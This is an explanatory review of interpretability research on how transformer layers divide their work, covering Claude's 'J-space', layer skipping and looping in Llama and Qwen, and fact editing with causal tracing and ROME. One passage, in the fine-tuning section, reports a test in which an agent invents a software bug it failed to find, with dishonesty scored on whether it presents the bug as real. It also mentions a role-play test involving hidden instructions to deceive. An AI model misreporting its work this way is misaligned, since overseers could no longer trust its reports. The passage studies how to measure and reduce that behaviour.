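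A calculation shows the order of the steps more clearly. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to complete "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the intermediate result 21 reached the top of the lens's ranking at about 71% of the depth, 42 at about 79%, and the answer 49 only in the last layers. The researchers also changed the intermediate results without the lens, by adding average differences between hidden states, and these changes affected the answer at the same depths. This is good evidence that Claude does the steps in order, but the order is specific to this calculation and doesn't show that layers at 71% specialise in addition.

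### Why J-space is not a subspace

The team calls the set of hidden states that a few lens vectors can make up the **J-space**. A hidden state belongs to it if one can write it as

**c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with no c below zero**

where the v's are lens vectors and k is small, usually at most 25. Both restrictions matter. There are more tokens in the vocabulary than numbers in a hidden state, and the lens vectors together usually span the whole residual stream. Without a limit on k, nearly every hidden state would therefore qualify.

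Despite its name, the J-space is not a linear subspace, which would contain the sum of any two of its members and every negative multiple of each. If the only lens vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and k is 1, the J-space contains (3, 0) and (0, 2), but not their sum (3, 2), which needs both vectors, or (−3, 0), which needs a negative weight. Removing the J-space therefore requires finding which lens vectors are active in each hidden state and removing those, rather than deleting a fixed block of dimensions.

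To measure how much the J-space holds at one time, the researchers rebuilt hidden states from lens vectors, adding vectors until another one helped no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically took about 25 vectors, which together explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what random directions explained.

Twenty-five vectors may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Claude had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the lens also showed "whale", "fish" and "ocean". In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared somewhere in the middle region, with one or two at any single layer.

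This small share of variance has a large influence on the model's answers. For 90 two-step prompts, the team found a direction for the intermediate concept by averaging hidden states, without using the lens. They split this direction into the part that up to 25 lens vectors could reproduce, which had roughly 10 to 15% of its variance, and the rest. Swapping the small part changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, and swapping the large part did so in 28%. When they also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers, swapping the large part worked in 6% of cases. The size of a component is therefore a poor guide to its importance, and a concept may take up far more of a hidden state than the model uses for a given purpose.

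### Three regions

Gurnee and colleagues divide Claude Sonnet 4.5 into an early region, a middle region from about 38% to 92% of the depth, and a short late region. They first compared layers by applying CKA to the lens vectors instead of to hidden states. Layers in the same region score as similar, so the chart of all pairs of layers shows three blocks. The researchers caution that sampling only 25 layers makes the borders look sharper than they are, and that in some models the change is more gradual or the blocks contain smaller ones.

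Other measurements change at about the same depths:

| Measurement | Early | Middle | Late |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How often the top lens tokens include the model's next token | Almost never | Slowly more often | Much more often |
| Excess kurtosis of the token scores | Near zero | High | Falls |
| Same top token at nearby positions | About as often as chance | More often | Falls back towards chance |
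| Dimensions the lens vectors occupy | Few | Most | Slightly more |

Excess kurtosis is the average fourth power of the standardised scores, minus 3. It is zero for scores that follow a bell curve and large when a few tokens score far above the others. If one token in 1,000 scores 1 and the rest score 0, the excess kurtosis is about 995. A value near zero in the early layers therefore means the lens output there is little more than noise.

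One experiment shows the difference between middle and late layers. The researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that "hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" over a range of middle layers. In the last layers it showed "edly", the token Claude was about to write.

The late region is the least controversial, since the last layers have to produce the next token and any lens should find it there. The early border is more doubtful because every measurement in the table comes from the lens, which might fail in early layers. An average over many prompts may describe the long route from those layers to the output very badly. The early lens vectors occupy few dimensions, which could be a sign of this failure. The researchers therefore needed a test that didn't use the lens.

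### A test with blended words

The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), exchanged several rounds of questions with the team while it was still working on its paper. Their theory predicts that information enters the workspace suddenly. For example, a person shown a barely visible picture should either see it or not, with little in between. They asked for a similar test of Claude.

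Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries. They mixed the token embeddings of country A and country B:

(1 − α) · e_B + α · e_A

With α = 0 the word is purely B, and with α = 1 it is purely A. For each layer, the researchers measured how far the hidden state had moved along the straight line from its value for pure B to its value for pure A. One can write this as

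**Share = (h − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / |h_A − h_B|²**

If h_B is (0, 0), h_A is (4, 0) and h is (1, 2), the share is 4/16, or 0.25. The calculation uses only hidden states, so it doesn't depend on the quality of the lens.

The researchers ran the test on 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. In the early layers, the share rose smoothly with α, so a blend at the input remained a blend. From about 38% of the depth, the share stayed close to 0 or 1 and jumped between them at some value of α. For the blends that were most ambiguous on average, the shares for individual sentences clustered around 0.5 in the early layers. Halfway through the middle region, most were near 0 or 1, so Claude represented one country rather than a blend in most sentences.

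This makes it unlikely that the border at 38% is purely an artefact of the lens. But the change is more gradual than the division into regions suggests. The range of α over which the hidden state moves from one country to the other shrinks mainly between 21% and 42% of the depth, so 38% is near the end of the change. When the input was an unblended country, the lens began to show it after only a few layers, so even according to the lens, the early region isn't completely empty.

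The test doesn't show whether early layers contain other concepts that Claude could put into words. It blended only country names, and choosing between two countries is different from working out that a passage is ironic or that a program has a bug. The sharpening could also have a simpler explanation than entry into a workspace, since a long series of non-linear layers can turn small differences into large ones. The paper cites Janiak and colleagues, who found similar sharp borders in the middle layers of other models.

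### What Claude can do without these concepts

If the J-space contained most of the model's grasp of meaning, removing its contents should damage nearly every task that involves understanding text. To test this, the researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors at every token position and at each layer in a chosen range. They spared the vectors for the intact model's ten most likely next tokens because they wanted to disrupt the reasoning, not the writing of the answer. Light, medium and heavy ablation covered different ranges of layers.

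Under heavy ablation, accuracy on the two-step questions fell from almost perfect to near zero. Sonnet 4.5 also did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at completing analogies, translating, summarising, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets and answering trivia questions. But its scores barely changed on these tasks:

- judging whether a text is positive or negative
- finding the answer to a question in a given passage
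- multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects
- picking the odd one out
- judging whether a sentence is grammatical

Most of these tasks depend on meaning. For example, finding the odd one out among four words requires knowing something about what they mean. Much of Claude's semantic processing therefore works without the most active J-space concepts. This processing may still happen in the middle layers, because the ablation removes only a few directions. The layers still run, and their hidden states keep at least 90% of their variance. The result fits a division within the middle layers better than one between the middle layers and the rest of the network.

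The researchers think the J-space is used for flexible reasoning but not for well-practised tasks. In one experiment, they gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude said the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But when the task was to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" for both kinds of task, but only the questions about the passage's language depended on it.

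This explanation fits the Spanish experiment well, but the task results could also reflect the kind of answer required. Most of the tasks Claude could still do involve choosing between options or copying words from a passage, while most of those it failed involve producing something new. Trivia and multiple-choice questions can test the same fact, but only the trivia score collapsed. Anthropic's summary for general readers lists recalling simple facts among the abilities that don't involve the J-space. That seems too broad if Claude can recognise the right answer among four but can't produce it unaided.

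Ablation also did much less damage on school-level maths problems when Claude wrote out its working than when it answered directly. The researchers suggest that the written text then holds the intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have to hold.

### Differences within the middle region

The J-space concepts don't do the same work throughout the middle region. One experiment used 63 descriptions that imply something without naming it, such as a trip that included "croissants, the Louvre, and a climb up the famous iron tower". Claude had to name either the country described or a different country. The researchers removed the lens vector for the implied concept, here "France", over one of two ranges:

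| Vector removed at | Naming the implied concept | Naming something else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 38–54% of the depth | Almost unchanged | About five times as many failures |
| 75–92% of the depth | Less likely | Even fewer failures |

In the later range, the "France" vector seems to help Claude say the word. In the earlier range, Claude seems to need the vector to avoid the word. Removing the vector for another concept of the same kind only slightly increased failures, so general damage doesn't explain the effect. An experiment that treated the middle region as one block would have missed the difference between the two ranges.

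The commentary by Dehaene and Naccache gives these two ranges as layers 9–13 and 18–22. These match the percentages if the 25 sampled layers are numbered from 0 to 24, because 9/24 is 38% and 22/24 is 92%.

### Fine-tuning and J-space concepts

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning can change behaviour by changing what appears in the J-space. They interrupted records of Haiku 4.5 at work, added a question asking it to reflect, and trained it only to write reflections based on Anthropic's written principles. The later tests never asked for reflections. In one test, Claude had to summarise its progress after an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one. The average dishonesty score, from 0 for openly admitting this to 1 for presenting the bug as real, fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after the training.

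After training, words such as "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the lens's readouts before Claude began to answer. Removing the lens vectors of 176 such tokens raised the score back to 0.22. The same removal left the untrained model's score at 0.25. On a second test, about role-play with hidden instructions to deceive, the removal undid only part of the improvement.

Most of the change on the first test therefore seems to have worked through concepts in the middle region. This doesn't show which layers' weights changed most, since a change in an early layer could add "honest" to the residual stream, where it would show up in lens readings from later layers.

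### Objections from the invited reviewers

The Jacobian lens has one vector per token, so it has no single vector for "blackmail" or "photosynthesis", which Claude's vocabulary splits into several tokens. To partly fix this, the team had Claude write short passages that each lead up to a particular word, then averaged the hidden states just before the word would appear. They did this for about 12,700 words, subtracted the average for all the other words and adjusted for directions in which hidden states vary a lot anyway. The resulting vectors found multi-token concepts about as well as single-token ones, while the Jacobian lens did worse the longer the word was. But these vectors sometimes gave the answer too early, as the tuned lens does. Neither method shows how concepts relate to one another, so we can't tell from a readout of "dog", "cat" and "chase" which animal is chasing the other.

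Anthropic published three invited reviews in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One is by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems. They accept that Claude has a privileged set of concepts, which it can report and use flexibly, but aren't convinced that these concepts form a single system. Some might be useful for arithmetic and others for creative writing, with little influence on each other. The lens selects directions that affect what the model says, so their unusually strong effects inside the model are not too surprising. Swapping intermediate steps answers part of this objection, since "spider" affects an answer that doesn't contain the word, but it doesn't show that one mechanism controls everything in the J-space.

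Dehaene and Naccache are more enthusiastic about the comparison with the brain and call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They still say that sudden, competitive entry into the workspace "remains to be fully demonstrated", although they accept the test with blended words as a step towards demonstrating it. They also point out that human working memory usually holds three or four items and that the brain's workspace depends on signals that travel in loops. Within one pass through a transformer, signals only go forward. Claude also has no body and, in their view, no lasting memory of its own past.

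Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience, and Butlin and his co-authors remain highly uncertain about it. The question matters little for the division into layers, because the swaps and ablations would have the same results if the team had called the J-space a scratchpad.

### Tests on open models

Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, wrote the third review. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, he repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a 64-layer model with public weights. They computed the lens from 25 prompts, and the original paper reports that ten were enough to beat the logit lens and the tuned lens. *JLence*, a separate reproduction written from scratch, runs on a Mac with Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models of up to 9 billion parameters. In its checks, the computed Jacobian matched the measured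 effects of small changes to the hidden states to within about 1 to 2%, which supports the calculation but doesn't test whether the regions exist.

Nanda found the evidence for a kind of working memory in Claude very strong, but was less sure about its detailed properties. His results on Qwen were mixed:

| Experiment on Qwen | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Changing what the model reports having in mind | Weak but positive effect |
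| Holding a concept in mind while copying a sentence | Moderate success |
| Finding and swapping steps in multilingual prompts | Replicated |
| Two-step factual questions | Swapping the answer worked better than swapping the step |
| Planning rhymes; arithmetic | Failed to replicate |

He thinks the failures may be due to mistakes in the replication or to Qwen's weaker abilities. The two-step result may not mean that Qwen used "France" as a step. The output vector for "Paris" may be close to the vector for "France" plus a direction that stands for capital cities, so swapping "France" for another country would also swap part of the answer. In Claude, swaps of the step took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, which counts against this explanation, but nothing ruled it out in Qwen.

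The replication also found that the lens showed single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean" when Qwen processed puns, crossword clues and the first lines of poems. When Nanda's group pushed the hidden states away from these tokens, Qwen recognised fewer puns and interpreted "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as advice about breakfast. Only removing the tokens' vectors had little effect. Nanda calls the finding preliminary, and pushing a hidden state hard in any direction can disrupt a model. If the finding holds up, the lens can show what a model is still working out as well as the results it has reached.

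The three regions were less distinct in Qwen. Nanda saw four or five partly overlapping blocks in the CKA chart, two or three of them in the part that corresponds to Claude's middle region. The borders at 38% and 92% may therefore be specific to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

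## Llama: skipping, reordering and repeating layers

The experiments on Claude changed the contents of hidden states, not the layers themselves. Researchers have also removed, reordered or repeated whole layers of a trained model. Earlier work had shown that image-recognition networks with the same additive design still worked well after layers were deleted or shuffled. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama 2 still works after a good deal of rearrangement to its middle layers, but only very little to its first and last layers.

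### Rearranging the middle of Llama 2

"Transformer Layers as Painters" compares a transformer to a line of painters who pass along a canvas, each adding a few strokes or none. If they all work in the same style, they can change places without ruining the picture. Sun and colleagues first skipped single layers of the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, or swapped neighbouring ones, and measured how well the model predicted words. Skipping one of the earliest layers was catastrophic, but skipping or swapping middle layers did little damage.

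They then altered a whole stretch of layers around the centre and made the stretch longer step by step. Five benchmarks covered science questions, common sense, pronouns, word prediction and school maths. The researchers rescaled each score so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant the intact model, and compared the medians. This is the order for Llama 2 7B, from least to most damage:

| Variant | What happens to the middle layers |
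| --- | --- |
| Looped parallel | All get the same input, their average output goes back in, three rounds in total |
| Random order | They run in a shuffled order (average of ten shuffles) |
| Reverse order | They run from last to first |
| Parallel | All get the same input, and their average output goes on |
| Skip | They don't run |
| Middle repeat | Copies of the central layer replace them |

Shuffling the middle layers did less harm than skipping them, so they still contribute when their input comes from an unfamiliar layer. They must therefore share a common format. But they aren't copies of one another, because replacing them with repeats of the central layer did much more harm than skipping them, and scores quickly fell to the level of guessing. The repeated layer pushed the hidden states further and further from their usual range, and their variance rose sharply in the last two layers.

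This is evidence against the middle layers working as a strict pipeline. If layer 18 could only work with what layer 12 had produced, reversing the two should hurt performance about as much as removing layer 18. Early, middle and late layers could still do different jobs, since all these variants left the layers at both ends of the model unchanged.

In the parallel variants, averaging the layers' outputs also shrinks the update. Each layer's output is its input plus what the layer adds, so the average of ten outputs contains only a tenth of what the ten layers add in total. Repeating the parallel step makes up for this, and the best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers. Some of the damage from running layers in parallel may therefore come from the smaller update rather than the lost order.

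Maths suffered most from nearly every change, followed by the science questions. With a few central layers in parallel, Llama 2 set up the right calculation for one maths problem but multiplied 42 by 3 and got 142. Sun and colleagues suggest that reasoning in steps depends more on layer order than tasks that need only a sense of what is plausible do. The maths benchmark, GSM8K, is also the only one of the five that requires a long written answer, which a single wrong digit can spoil. This can't fully explain the results, because the science questions also suffered and they are multiple-choice.

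The pattern also held in Mistral 7B, and in larger versions of Llama 2 when the researchers skipped the same share of layers. Pythia was more sensitive, especially to changes in order. BERT gave similar results, but the standard test for BERT includes fine-tuning, so the model had a chance to adapt. The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 2 on science questions after removing layers, which helped when they had removed fewer than 30% of the layers but made results worse when they had removed more.

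### Four proposed stages

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted each layer of several GPT-2 and Pythia models in turn, and also swapped each pair of adjacent layers. The altered models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. The main exceptions were changes to the first layer and, in Pythia, a swap of the last two layers. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

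The researchers proposed four stages based on these results and several other measurements. One measurement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and increases as they become more different.

| Stage | Proposed work | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detokenisation | Combine tokens that belong to one word or name | Deleting the first layer ruins predictions; early attention goes more to the previous five tokens |
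| Feature engineering | Build up features of the context | Probes improve and patching has its strongest effects; the logit lens shows little progress towards the final prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn the features into candidates for the next token | "Prediction neurons" appear around the midpoint; the KL divergence from the final prediction falls |
| Residual sharpening | Remove features and candidates that are no longer useful | "Suppression neurons" outnumber prediction neurons; MLP outputs are at their largest |

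Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the model's output matrix gives the neuron's direct effect on the score of every token. Neurons that strongly raise the scores of a few tokens are classified as prediction neurons, and those that strongly lower them as suppression neurons. Prediction neurons were most common about 85% of the way through the model.

The evidence is stronger for some stages than for others. Lad and colleagues found an attention head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B that links the last token of a four-token word to its first, which is the kind of mechanism detokenisation requires. The evidence for feature engineering comes mostly from other groups' probing and patching results. The lack of progress on the logit lens is only weak additional evidence, because that method often fails in early layers.

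"Ensembling" means that the model predicts the next token by combining signals from many neurons. To test this, the researchers trained probes on 32 highly active neurons to predict whether the next token would be "ing". Probes on groups of neurons were more accurate than a probe on any single neuron. This is consistent with ensembling but only weak evidence for it, because combining several imperfect signals nearly always works better than using one.

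The layer deletions distinguish only the ends of the network from its middle. The border at the midpoint is based on the neuron counts and the logit lens. Lad and colleagues call the borders between stages fuzzy and say several stages can run at once.

### After the midpoint of Llama 3.1

Csordás and colleagues found a sharper change at the midpoint of Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They compared the length of what each layer adds with the length of the residual stream at that point:

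‖a(l) + m(l)‖ / ‖h(l)‖

The ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers. Layers before this drop mostly added vectors that pointed partly against the existing hidden state, which erases features, while layers after it mostly strengthened the features already there.

Some decline in the ratio is unavoidable because the stream grows as layers add to it. A vector of length 10 is half as long as a stream of length 20, but only a tenth as long as one of length 100. But gradual growth doesn't explain a sudden drop or the change in direction.

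The researchers then skipped a layer s and measured how much each later layer l changed what it added:

**Relative change = ‖(h(l+1) − h(l)) − (h̄(l+1) − h̄(l))‖ / ‖h(l+1) − h(l)‖**

Here h comes from the intact run and h̄ from the run without layer s. If layer l normally adds (3, 4) but adds (3, 1) when layer s is missing, the relative change is 3/5, or 0.6. They took the largest value over all positions and prompts to catch layers that matter only occasionally.

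Skipping a layer in the first half of the model greatly changed what later layers did. Skipping one in the second half changed later layers much less, but it altered the next-token prediction about as much as skipping an early one did. The late layers therefore seem to contribute to the prediction largely independently of one another. The logit lens supports this reading, since its predictions also begin to approach the final one about halfway through the model.

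In another version, the researchers skipped a layer only up to a certain token and measured the effects only on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network then had almost no effect, except for a few layers near the output. For the last layers, the architecture partly explains this. Later positions receive information from earlier ones through attention, so whatever layer 75 adds can reach them only through the five remaining layers. But layer 45 has 35 layers after it, so its weak effect needs another explanation. Late layers also affect later text through the tokens they help choose, but this test excludes that effect by keeping the text fixed.

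If late layers mostly refine the next prediction, removing some of them should do little harm on tests where only the top answer counts. Csordás and colleagues cite a consistent result from Gromov and colleagues, who removed half of a model's layers with little effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. Performance on maths fell more.

### Harder questions, same depth

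A transformer that solves a problem in several steps within one pass has to do the later steps in later layers. Longer problems should therefore make more use of late layers. To test this, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score:

**d = Σ l · e(l) / Σ e(l)**

where e(l) is the effect of skipping layer l on later layers at later token positions. They used competition maths problems at several levels of difficulty and questions that chain together a known number of facts, with 20 examples per level. The depth score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of facts.

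They also gave Llama sums with several steps and replaced the hidden state of one token at a time with an uninformative average. Llama's answers depended on all the numbers until about the middle of the network and on hardly any of them afterwards. If Llama had worked through the steps in order, its answers should have depended on the numbers for the last step until a later layer. The results for two-step factual questions were less clear.

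The linear maps between a small and a large Qwen model (Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 14B) also suggested that extra layers do no new kind of computation. But the researchers measured each map's error relative to the length of the vector it had to predict, and this can hide a small but important component. A map that missed a component making up 5% of the vector's squared length, but got the rest right, would have a relative error of only about 0.22. The researchers also tested just one pair of models.

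Not every model followed the pattern. Qwen 3 32B used all its layers, and it started to combine much information from earlier tokens only around layer 40. Small transformers the researchers trained from scratch on arithmetic did use later layers for later steps, so the architecture allows it. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on the same kind of arithmetic seemed at first to have a similar effect, but in individual examples only the last one or two tokens before the answer had changed. The researchers take this as a sign that fine-tuning may not be enough to change how a pretrained model computes.

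### Llama and Claude on two-step problems

These results seem to contradict the experiments on Claude. In those experiments, the steps of a calculation appeared in order well past the midpoint, and swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer.

The results may differ partly because Llama 3.1, which dates from 2024, is worse at doing several steps without writing them down. Nanda's group also could not fully reproduce the Claude results on Qwen, so this ability may well vary between models. The tasks differed too. Many of the Llama measurements used GSM8K solutions, which spell out each step, so no single token requires much computation, while the Claude prompts required an immediate answer. This can't explain the whole difference, because the sums and chained questions in the Llama study also required an immediate answer.

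The choice of measure probably matters more, because the depth score counts only effects on later tokens. When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the next token is the answer, so the score would not count any computation at the last position that helps produce it.

Skipping a layer also tests something different from swapping a concept. Suppose a layer at 45% of the depth adds "spider" to the residual stream and a layer at 80% uses it. Skipping a layer at 70% may then change very little, although swapping "spider" for "ant" at that depth would change the answer. Similarly, attention may copy the numbers in a sum to the last position by the middle of the network, and the model may add them there much later. Replacing the original tokens' hidden states after the copying would then have no effect, even if the model hasn't added the numbers yet.

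Finally, the relative-change formula gives most weight to the largest parts of a representation. Anthropic describes the J-space patterns, which represent concepts that Claude can put into words, as smaller in magnitude than Claude's other representations. A change in a few small directions could therefore reverse a model's answer while barely changing the formula's result.

Given these differences, both sets of results could be true of one model. Late layers might use concepts from earlier layers but add little that the layers after them build on. Running both kinds of test on the same model and prompts would show how much of the conflict remains.

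### How much of the depth is effective?

Later studies use the term "effective depth" for the point after which layers mostly refine the prediction. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, located this point in three ways. The first is where layers switch from erasing features to strengthening them. The second is where the KL divergence between the logit lens and the final prediction falls below half its maximum. The third is where more than 30% of the five most likely tokens on the logit lens match the final five. These are the results for the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K, as relative depth:

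| Model | Erasing to strengthening | KL divergence | Top five tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | 75% | 82% | 86% |
| 7B | 75% | 93% | 96% |
| 14B | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 32B | 73% | 92% | 95% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models of all sizes leave much of their depth unused, but only their first measure clearly supports this. By the third measure, all but the last few layers of the larger models are effective. The measures can also differ greatly for the same model. For one small reasoning model, the effective depth was 7% by the KL measure and 86% by the top-five measure. The researchers acknowledge that their logit-lens measures are somewhat unstable.

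Two of their comparisons depend less on exactly where the border lies. Versions of Qwen trained to write long chains of reasoning had no greater effective depth than the originals. Their better reasoning therefore seems to come from writing more steps, each of which gives the model another pass through all its layers. Contest maths also didn't consistently require more depth than school maths, though by the first measure both required somewhat more than a common-sense test in the 14B models.

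Different training can make a model use its late layers more. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (Kapl, Angelis and colleagues, 2025) studied models that gain layers during training. Each model starts with a few layers, and the researchers repeatedly insert copies of four middle layers, which then learn separately. On a small reasoning task, an ordinary 24-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models' accuracy kept rising up to the last layer.

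With the better of two growing methods, scores rose from 13.8 to 18.6 on maths word problems and from 34.8 to 47.3 on a set of simple reasoning tasks. The score on factual questions hardly changed, from 18.6 to 19.1. Greater use of late layers may explain the gain in maths but not the gain on the simple reasoning tasks. A rival method raised the simple reasoning score to 44.4 but lowered the maths score, and its late layers did even less than those of the ordinary model.

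Growth also changed the roles of the middle layers. Kapl and colleagues could swap neighbouring blocks of four layers in a grown model with relatively little damage, but reversing the order of four layers did much more harm. The same roles recurred from block to block. For instance, the third layer in each block drew directly on the output of almost all earlier layers. The early, middle and late scheme leaves out this repeating functional specialisation.

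Protein models also tend to have weak late layers. Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, ran similar tests on 26 protein models from seven families. These models treat amino acids much as language models treat tokens. Some predict the next amino acid and others fill in hidden ones. In nearly all of them, skipping late layers had little effect on the remaining computation, and in most families this pattern was clearer in larger models.

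The exception was ESM3, which accepts both a protein's sequence and its three-dimensional structure. The first 60% of its layers added little to its predictions of how mutations affect a protein, and most of the improvement came later. Hidden states for the sequence and structure of the same protein were very similar in those early layers and diverged afterwards. Siji and colleagues suggest that ESM3 first brings its two kinds of input into a common form and does most of its processing after that. If so, the kind of input a model takes can change which layers do most of the processing. The usual pattern of weak late layers also appears in models that weren't trained on language, so finding it in a language model is not evidence that the model's middle layers handle meaning.

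### Repeating a block of middle layers

If middle layers share a format, a model might do better if it ran some of them twice. Sun and colleagues tried this with Llama 2, and it always did worse than the intact model. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) ran blocks of Gemma 2 2B three times, and every choice of block lowered the model's accuracy on a pronoun test.

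The researchers got better results by averaging the hidden states from before and after each repeat, which keeps the states closer to their usual range. The best blocks to repeat were roughly 40 to 60% of the way through the model. Accuracy rose from 68.8% to 69.5% on the pronoun test and from 25.0% to 26.0% on GSM8K. Each gain is smaller than its margin of error, and the researchers had chosen the block by its score on the pronoun test. Most of the other scores for the Gemma models also rose slightly, while Llama 3 8B gained on some tests and lost on others. Adding random noise of the same size mostly did worse than repeating layers, so the repeats may have a small real effect.

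In *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) report far larger gains. For each maths question, they left the model's weights unchanged and searched for a sequence of skipped and repeated layers that gave the right answer. With Qwen3-8B, the share of questions solved rose from 42.3% to 92.4% at the easiest level and from 8.6% to 44.2% at the hardest. But the search checks each attempt against the known answer and keeps any success, even a lucky one. If each attempt had a 1% chance of being right by luck, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 63% of the time.

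Li and colleagues also found that harder questions more often needed repeated layers. This is compatible with the evidence that models don't use more depth for harder problems, because that evidence concerns unmodified models, which can't run a layer twice. Part of the increase also arises because the standard model solves fewer of the hard questions, so a larger share of those that the search solves must need some change to the layers.

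Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues repeated the work in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) and tested how much of the gain was luck. They chose the five layer sequences that did best on one set of questions and tried them on another. For 43% of the new questions, at least one of the five gave the right answer, compared with 37% when the unmodified model made five attempts with random sampling. Changing the layers therefore helps more than random sampling does, though much less than the search results suggest.

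Li's group had also trained a small network to choose a sequence of layers for each question in advance. In the replication, this network improved results only where it fixed the format of the answers. Once a better prompt had fixed the format, the network's first choice was always the normal layer order.

Westerhoff and colleagues also tried repeating and removing every possible block of layers in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. Repeating or removing a block that included layers from both sides of layer 6 ruined the model's accuracy. Removing layers after layer 25 did little harm. Repeating layers 18 to 22 improved the results on part of a multiple-choice test, but this was the best result from the many blocks tested.

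Repeating a block of layers can help more than repeating each layer separately. *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Looping* (2026) compares the two in a model with 28 layers. Running layers 9 to 17 as a block four times instead of once raised accuracy on longer reasoning problems from 70.0% to 78.7%. Repeating each layer before moving on to the next used a similar amount of computation but raised accuracy by only 0.8 to 1.7 points. The benefit thus depends on going through different layers in turn, which would make no difference if they all did the same work.

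## Factual recall: where a fact is found and where it can be changed

Removing or repeating layers shows how much a model depends on them, but not which weights to train to change a particular ability. With facts, researchers can test this more directly by finding the layer where a fact seems to sit, changing the weights there and checking whether the model gives the new answer. This approach seemed to work in 2022, but a year later another group found that, for individual facts, the search results were almost unrelated to where edits succeeded.

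### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model from 2019. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it should complete with "Seattle", and ran each prompt three times. In the first run they saved all the hidden states. In the second they added random noise to the token embeddings of "The Space Needle", so that the model usually lost the answer. The third run repeated the second, except that they put back one clean hidden state, at one layer and one token position, and let the model carry on from there. The effect of that hidden state is

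**P(answer, with noise and one state restored) − P(answer, with noise only)**

Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the information behind the answer is present. This method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, about 31% of the way through the model, brought back 8.7 of those points. Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, as expected, because the model has to produce its answer there.

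A hidden state at layer 15 contains everything that earlier layers have added, so this result doesn't show which layers supplied the fact. The researchers therefore restored MLP and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. In another test, they restored a clean state near the input but fixed the later MLPs at that position to their outputs from the noisy run. The clean state then lost its effect, so it seems to act through the middle MLPs.

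Meng and his co-authors concluded that middle-layer MLPs retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt. The maps are less precise than they look because researchers usually restore the MLP outputs of five or ten neighbouring layers together.

### Writing a new fact into one layer

To test this conclusion, the group changed the weights. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second weight matrix of an MLP as a memory that turns a key into a value. The key k is the vector that enters this matrix at the last subject token, and the value is what the MLP then adds to the residual stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, one first averages k over 50 short random texts that end with "The Space Needle". Next, one searches for a value v that makes the model answer "Paris"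 while leaving its predictions for "The Space Needle is a" nearly unchanged. Finally, one changes the matrix W so that k produces v:

**W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)**

The matrix C describes how keys usually vary in Wikipedia text, and including it limits the disturbance to other facts.

Suppose C and W are both the identity matrix, the key is (1, 0), and the new value is (0, 1). After the edit, (1, 0) produces (0, 1), and the key (0, 1), which is at right angles to the edited key, still produces (0, 1). But the key (0.6, 0.8), which used to produce (0.6, 0.8), now produces (0, 1.4). An edit can therefore also change the output for subjects with similar keys.

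In a test with thousands of invented facts, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one after almost every ROME edit, and did so for 96.4% of rewordings. For neighbouring subjects, whose answers should not have changed, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before editing. When Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different layers, edits carried over to rewordings best at layer 18, close to the peak in the traces. They took this as confirmation that they had found where the facts are stored.

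### The same comparison, fact by fact

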